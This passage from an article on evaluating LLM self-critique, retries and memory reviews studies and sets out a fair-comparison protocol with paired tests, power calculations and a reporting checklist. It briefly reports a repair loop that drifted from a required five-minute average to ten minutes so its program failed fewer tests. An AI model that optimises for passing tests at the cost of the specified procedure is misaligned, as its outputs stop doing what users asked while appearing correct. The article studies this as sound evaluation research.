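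*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test from an Amazon system that diagnoses alarms in fulfilment centres. The system follows a written procedure with 44 decision points. To save time during an alarm, a model writes a small program for each decision in advance, tests it on labelled past cases and repairs it. In one arm the model rewrote the program directly from the failed cases, and in the other it first wrote a short diagnosis. Some runs also had a data trace, a record of an agent's work on sample cases, including the real data, the agent's code and whether its verdict was right.

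The table gives the average percentage of programs that passed every held-out case after up to three rounds of repair with Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Failed cases only | Failed cases and a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Without the data trace | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| With the data trace | 92.8 | 94.5 |

The diagnosis helped only when the model also had the trace. Kujanpää and colleagues think that without the trace the model wasted rounds on wrong hypotheses. Given ten rounds, though, the diagnosis arm reached 94.3% without the trace, while the arm without a diagnosis levelled off around 92.5%. So reflection seems to work without the trace but take more rounds. The model got the same kind of failure information in both arms, so this comparison comes closer than most agent studies to isolating the effect of the written diagnosis. The diagnosis still takes an extra model call each round, and its 1.7-point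 advantage is less than one program in 44.

Clarifying the instructions brought a bigger gain. Adding labelled cases for the troublesome decisions raised the score from 94.5% to 96.6%, and rewording an ambiguous part of the procedure then raised it to 99.9%. On that ambiguous part, the repair loop had made a nearly correct program worse. The first version averaged readings over five minutes, as the procedure required, with a small mistake at the edge of the time window. Two rounds later, the program averaged over ten minutes and failed fewer tests, but it no longer followed the procedure.

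### Simple retries as a baseline

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared simple retries with three published coding agents, which they reran on HumanEval. The agents were Reflexion, LDB (which debugs its programs) and LATS (which searches through alternative solutions). One baseline called GPT-4 again, up to five times, if a program failed the example tests, and raised the temperature a little each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this baseline, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection might help on harder programming tasks.

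Recent papers still make comparisons without such a baseline. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls Reflexion's lead over a single GPT-4 answer on HumanEval striking. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports that Reflexion with an 8-billion-parameter model solved 66.1% of ALFWorld's household tasks within one attempt, 76.0% within two and 80.7% within three, but gives no results for plain retries. If solved tasks stayed solved, as they normally do in Reflexion, the second attempt solved 29% of the tasks that the first had failed, and the third solved 20% of those that remained. Blind resampling in the 100-question example recovers 30% and then 20%. The reflections may have helped, as they seemed to in Shinn and colleagues' original ALFWorld test, but these figures can't show whether they did.

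### Whether stored lessons beat more attempts

Newer agents keep lessons from past tasks and retrieve them for similar ones. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a method has to beat direct retries before its gains can be credited to memory. The paper compares several methods on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt.

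| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 35.8 |
| No memory, up to 50 steps instead of 30 | 65.1 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 38.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 64.0 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 37.3 |
| Hippo | 72.9 | 42.5 | 46.4 | 43.6 |

The two older memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, were hardly better than no memory, and allowing more steps beat both with every model. Hippo did much better. It attempts each task eight times, compares the successes with the failures, and stores a lesson along with the conditions in which it applies. Extra attempts alone don't raise the average success of a single attempt, so the lessons must have contained useful information. One quite specific lesson, from a task about adding members to a software project, raised success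 on four very similar tasks from none of eight attempts to all eight.

Plain retries might work about as well as memory for an agent with a reliable way to check whether it has succeeded. On four of the five websites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory averaged 64.3% per attempt but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo's single-attempt average on the same sites works out to 71.8%. An agent without a reliable check has more to gain from memory.

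How an agent forms its lessons also matters. When Song and colleagues' system summarised each attempt separately and kept every summary, it scored 61.3%, below the agent with no memory. In seven of the nine settings in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), agents that stored general lessons did worse than agents that stored records of what they had done. Both results suggest that a model's own account of why it failed can mislead it later.

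Placebo tests of memory give mixed results. Song and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing condensed experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently reduce success. *VibeMemBench* (2026) reports that relevant experience helped coding agents, but an irrelevant passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat helped none of the three models tested. That rules out extra text as the cause of the gain. An agent can easily ignore a passage about dumplings, so a lesson from an unrelated programming task would be a stricter placebo.

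*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies the idea of a fixed history to memory. Its agents save notes to files because their working context is periodically cleared. The researchers split each run at the first clearing and kept everything the same except the notes. Erasing the notes lowered success by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5, so the agents clearly used their notes. But these notes help an agent continue its current task, so losing them is more like losing half-finished work than losing a lesson from an earlier failure.

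## How to design a fair comparison

Verma's and İşcan's trials come closest to separating a critique's effect from the effects of everything else that changes on a second attempt, and a general protocol can borrow much of their design. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's critiques of its own failed programs help it fix them. Each programming task has public tests, which the researcher can run after every attempt, and hidden tests, which the researcher uses only for final scoring.

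### Decisions to make before the first run

The first step is to specify the claim, because "the critique helps" can mean several things, and each needs a different comparison. It may mean that the critique loop outperforms fresh attempts on the same budget, that the content of the critique improves the next program, or that the model can improve on the best answer it could have given at the start.

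Every arm that allows retries should use the same stopping signal, ending the run when a program passes the public tests. If only the critique arm could stop this way, gains due to the tests would look like gains from the critique. For tasks without tests, every arm can run for a fixed number of rounds and pick its final answer by the same rule, such as a vote among all the answers it produced.

Output tokens are the best unit for the budget, and the one most favourable to the loop. The resampling arm writes no critiques, so it can write more programs with the same number of tokens. The researcher should therefore also compare the arms after equal numbers of programs. One run is enough for both comparisons. Verma recorded a verdict after each of up to eight retries and read the score for every smaller number of retries from the same run. Mirzaei's sampling curve can be used in a similar way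 for tasks scored by voting. The placebo arm should get as many retries as the critique arm.

The researcher should choose the questions before seeing any answers. A researcher studying hard questions has to use earlier answers to find them, but should then discard those answers and draw new ones in every arm, as İşcan did. Otherwise, some of the recovery will be regression to the mean.

Finally, the researcher registers the main contrast, the statistical test, the number of questions, the rules for excluding data and how to interpret each possible result. İşcan calculated in advance that the trial had a 72% chance of confirming one main effect and an 83% chance of confirming the other if the effects matched their size in an earlier stage. If they were half as large, the chances fell to between 16% and 38%. İşcan therefore committed to describing a non-significant result in the expected direction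 as a failure to confirm the effect, not as a refutation. İşcan timestamped the plan only in the project's own version control. A public registry would help outsiders check that nobody changed the plan later.

### An invented example with five arms

In this invented example, the researcher runs five arms on 500 tasks.

| Arm | What the model gets | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The task | 60% |
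| Single answer with a fuller prompt | The task and the instructions from the critique prompt | 63% |
| Resampling | The task and those instructions, in fresh attempts on an equal budget | 66% |
| Placebo feedback | The task, the instructions, its failed program and a message with no usable content | 64% |
| Real critique | The task, the instructions, its failed program and its own critique | 68% |

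The last three arms start from the programs in the single-answer arm and retry only those that fail the public tests. We assume that the resampling arm scores 66% whether the budget is counted in tokens or in programs.

| Contrast | Difference in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Critique minus single answer | +8 | The gain from the whole procedure, before and after |
| Fuller prompt minus single answer | +3 | The value of giving the instructions at the start |
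| Critique minus resampling | +2 | Whether the loop is a better use of the budget |
| Critique minus placebo | +4 | The effect of the critique's content |
| Placebo minus resampling | −2 | The effect of the model seeing its own failed answer |

Comparing only the scores before and after revision would attribute all 8 points of improvement to the critique. Resampling gains 6 points without any critique, and a single call with the fuller prompt gains 3. The critique's content adds 4 points, but 2 of these only offset the harm done by showing the model its failed program. A developer who switched from resampling to critiques would therefore gain 2 points, while the 4-point gain is more relevant to research on whether models can write informative critiques.

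None of these contrasts properly tests whether the model can improve on its best first answer, because the retries start from programs written with the weaker prompt. A test of that claim should use the fuller prompt to generate the shared first programs, in line with Kamoi and colleagues' requirements.

### Comparing the arms question by question

All the arms attempt the same tasks, so the researcher can compare them task by task. For the critique and the placebo, the 500 tasks might divide like this:

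| | Placebo arm right | Placebo arm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critique arm right | 310 | 30 |
| Critique arm wrong | 10 | 150 |

The evidence about the difference comes from the 40 discordant pairs. If the critique's content had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either arm, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. If b and c are the two discordant counts, the statistic is

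(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the content effect is 1.5 to 6.5 points.

An analysis that ignored the pairing would treat 68% and 64% as scores from two separate sets of 500 tasks. Its interval would run from about −1.9 to 9.9 points, so the same data would look inconclusive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance, because it needs no extra data. Pairing helps whenever the two arms tend to do badly on the same questions. Starting the retry arms from the same first programs reduces variance further, because the arms then have identical results on the 300 tasks solved on the first attempt.

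The comparison with resampling is less clear. If the critique arm solves 25 tasks that the resampling arm misses, and the resampling arm solves 15 that the critique arm misses, the statistic is 2.5 and the interval is −0.5 to 4.5 points. Testing the 8-point gain over the single answer would be pointless because, as in Renze and Guven's experiment, no right answer can become wrong.

The 3.84 threshold is only approximate when there are few discordant pairs. An exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly, and both Verma and İşcan used it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is too cautious. In their calculations, its false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, against a nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.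 It stayed within the 5% level in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients improved and 6 got worse, which gives p = 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p. The researcher should choose the version before seeing the results.

### How many questions the experiment needs

The required number of questions depends on the difference to be detected and on how often the methods disagree. Let p₁ be the share of questions that only one method gets right, and p₂ the share that only the other gets right. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives this formula:

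n = [z₁ √(p₁ + p₂) + z₂ √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. Suppose the researcher expects 10% of questions to favour the critique and 5% to favour the placebo, a difference of 5 points. Then

n = [1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384]² / 0.05² ≈ 470.

Miller's formula gives 464, because it treats the variance slightly differently. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a guide to perception experiments, also finds that published formulas give slightly different numbers and that none is clearly right. The guess about how often the two methods disagree matters much more than the choice of formula. If one method did better on 20% of questions and the other on 15%, the difference would still be 5 points, but detecting it would take about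 1,100 questions. A small pilot on other questions can improve this guess.

Detecting small differences takes many tasks. In the invented example, the critique does better than resampling on 5% of tasks and worse on 3%. Detecting that 2-point lead with 80% power would take about 1,570 tasks, so the example's 500 tasks are enough to detect the content effect but not the advantage over resampling.

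### Variation between questions and between runs

A score would change if the researcher had picked other questions, and also if the model had answered the same questions again. Miller separates the two:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n.

Answering each question K times and averaging the scores divides the variance from randomness in the answers by K, but leaves the variance from differences in question difficulty unchanged. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are sampled.

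Repeated runs can help even more when the compared methods are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in models' answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models scoring near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

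Running each task several times doesn't increase the number of tasks in the sample. Five runs on 500 tasks give 500 average scores per arm, and the researcher should calculate the standard error from the 500 paired differences between those averages. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these averages because it requires right-or-wrong outcomes. Each run should also generate a new first program for every task, or the results will leave out the variation among first programs.

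A single run gives error bars that include both kinds of variation, as long as the random draws for different questions are independent. By Miller's formula, Mirzaei seems too pessimistic in describing the intervals in the budget-matched trial as leaving out variation between runs. But a single run can't show how much of the noise repetition would remove, or reveal anything that shifts the whole run at once.

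The choice of prompt wording and of model grader can shift the measured improvement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology. Adding questions narrows the error bars, but the result still depends on one wording and one grader. Researchers should therefore repeat the main comparison with a few critique prompts and, where a model does the grading, with more than one grader.

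Several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages, don't provide independent evidence. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark. Pooling several models' results on the same tasks, as İşcan did, creates the same problem, since a task that favors one arm may favor it for every model. Researchers can correct for this by treating all the results for one passage or task as a cluster.

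Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time never does. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the model under study.

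### Several comparisons

With three contrasts, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is higher than 5%. Holm's correction deals with this by testing the smallest p-value against 0.05/3, the next against 0.05/2 and the last against 0.05, and stopping at the first failure. In the invented example, the mid-p values are about 0.0015 for the content effect, 0.07 for the effect of seeing the failed program and 0.12 for the advantage over resampling. The first is below 0.0167 and passes. The second is above 0.025, so the procedure stops there.

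At the corrected threshold of 0.0167, detecting the 5-point difference would take about 625 questions instead of 470. Naming one main contrast in advance avoids the need for the extra questions, as long as the paper's main claim is based on that contrast.

The registered plan should specify which comparisons to correct for, since that choice can determine whether a difference is significant, as it did for most of the significant differences in Mirzaei's trial. Rankings raise the same problem. *evalci (2026)*, which introduces a software library for such tests, found that in one public comparison, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other weren't significant after correction.

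For more complicated designs, a single statistical model can include every arm and question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that such a model reproduces Miller's results for two methods and extends them to any number of methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommends similar models, which also estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation.

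### When there is no significant difference

The critique's 2-point lead over resampling isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two methods work equally well, because the confidence interval ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 4 points.

A claim of equivalence needs its own test. The researcher decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say ±2 points, and then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that range, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the data don't establish equivalence. If the methods really were equal and disagreed on 8% of tasks, showing equivalence with 80% power would take about 1,700 tasks.

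It also helps to test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* uses a check from earlier work by Kaplan, in which the researcher compares two samples from the same model. Here, the researcher would run the resampling arm twice and analyse the two runs as if they were different treatments. A clear difference between them would suggest a fault in the set-up. Kaplan's method also includes positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. A critique that contains the corrected program could serve as one. If the experiment can't detect the benefit of that critique, it is unlikely to detect the benefit of an ordinary one.

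### Common faults

| Fault | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy retries, in which the model always chooses its most likely next word | Resampling returns the same text every time and can't improve | Use the same non-zero temperature for retries in every arm, and count identical answers |
| A loop that never fires | The loop's score is really that of a single answer | Report how often the loop acted, and add a version that always runs |
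| Prompts tuned for one arm | The better-tuned arm wins because of its wording | Give every arm the same number of drafts on separate questions, then freeze the prompts |
| A comparison arm without the treatment's stopping signal | The critique gets credit for the signal | Let every arm stop on the same signal |
| A length limit that affects one arm more | The score partly measures which answers fit the limit | Report how often each arm reached the limit |

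Verma ran into the first fault before the main experiment, and also caught a token limit that restricted only one arm and a script that removed programs' leading indentation, which can break Python code.

Tuning is hard to make fair. Mirzaei fixed every method's settings in advance, because choosing the best settings requires knowing the right answers. This keeps the test answers from influencing the settings but may understate what a well-tuned method can do. Researchers can avoid that influence by tuning on separate development questions, but equal tuning effort is still hard to define when one method needs a critique prompt and another needs only the task.

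Faults in scoring are easy to miss because they can affect every arm. Mirzaei tested the grading program on correct answers to all 1,819 questions in the two benchmarks, each written in six formats, and it accepted every one. But the analysis still scored Best-of-8 as a different method, because it inferred the method behind each result from the form of the stored data. A cross-check of one number revealed the mistake. İşcan found an error in how an earlier analysis pooled its results, and added an automatic check that the totals matched the sum of the separate groups.

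### Whether a placebo can be inert

Any text in a prompt can change what a language model writes, so a placebo critique is not inert like a sugar pill. İşcan cites work in which changing a prompt's format altered accuracy even though the meaning stayed the same. A generic reminder to check each step may make a model more careful, in which case comparing it with a real critique will understate the effect of the critique's content. Another placebo might confuse the model and make the real critique look better than it is.

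Matching the form of the messages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. İşcan's placebo still differed from the real feedback in vocabulary and in how many numbers it contained. Length can matter too. When Gumaan padded a neutral message to the length of the error message, one estimate of the effect of the error message's meaning fell from 2.84 to 2.43 log probability units.

A researcher can use several placebos with different weaknesses. One could be generic advice, another a real critique of a different program, and a third neutral text of the same length. *Form, Not Content? (2026)* allows for two of these approaches, since its placebos either remove the relevant error content or pair tasks with the wrong errors. If the three placebo arms in the invented example score 64%, 61% and 65%, the real critique, at 68%, leads by 3 to 7 points. The direction of the effect then doesn't depend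 on the choice of placebo, but its size does, so the researcher should report the range.

Each placebo needs checking for hidden information. Gumaan used a different failed command as a placebo, but it was another altered version of the same correct command and shared most of its text with the command being scored. A critique of an unrelated program avoids this overlap but might lead the model to look for a bug that isn't there. A false critique of the right program is worse, because models may act on it, as GPT-4 did in the graph-colouring experiment.

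None of the three placebos mentions the functions and values in the failed program, so the critique could beat all of them by naming the relevant parts of the code without correctly diagnosing the fault. A fourth placebo could list those parts without comment. If the claim is that the critique beats every placebo, each comparison can use the ordinary 5% significance level, because the claim fails if any comparison fails. The placebos' shared weakness doesn't affect the comparison with resampling, so a developer who only wants the better method doesn't need a placebo.

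### Reporting checklist

- The exact claim, the contrast that tests it, and where and when the researcher registered the plan.
- The full prompts for every arm, including the placebos, and how much tuning each arm received.
- The stopping signal, and whether every arm had it.
- The model version and temperature, the number of calls, and the input and output tokens that each arm used.
- How the researcher chose the questions, and how many the analysis left out.
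- How often the loop ran, how many retries repeated the previous text, and how many reached a length limit.
- Scores for all the arms, the correction and corruption rates, and both discordant counts for each main contrast.
- An interval for each difference, the number of runs, the treatment of related questions, and the correction for several comparisons.
- The smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect, and the margin behind any claim of equivalence.
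- The individual answers and grades, so that others can rescore them.
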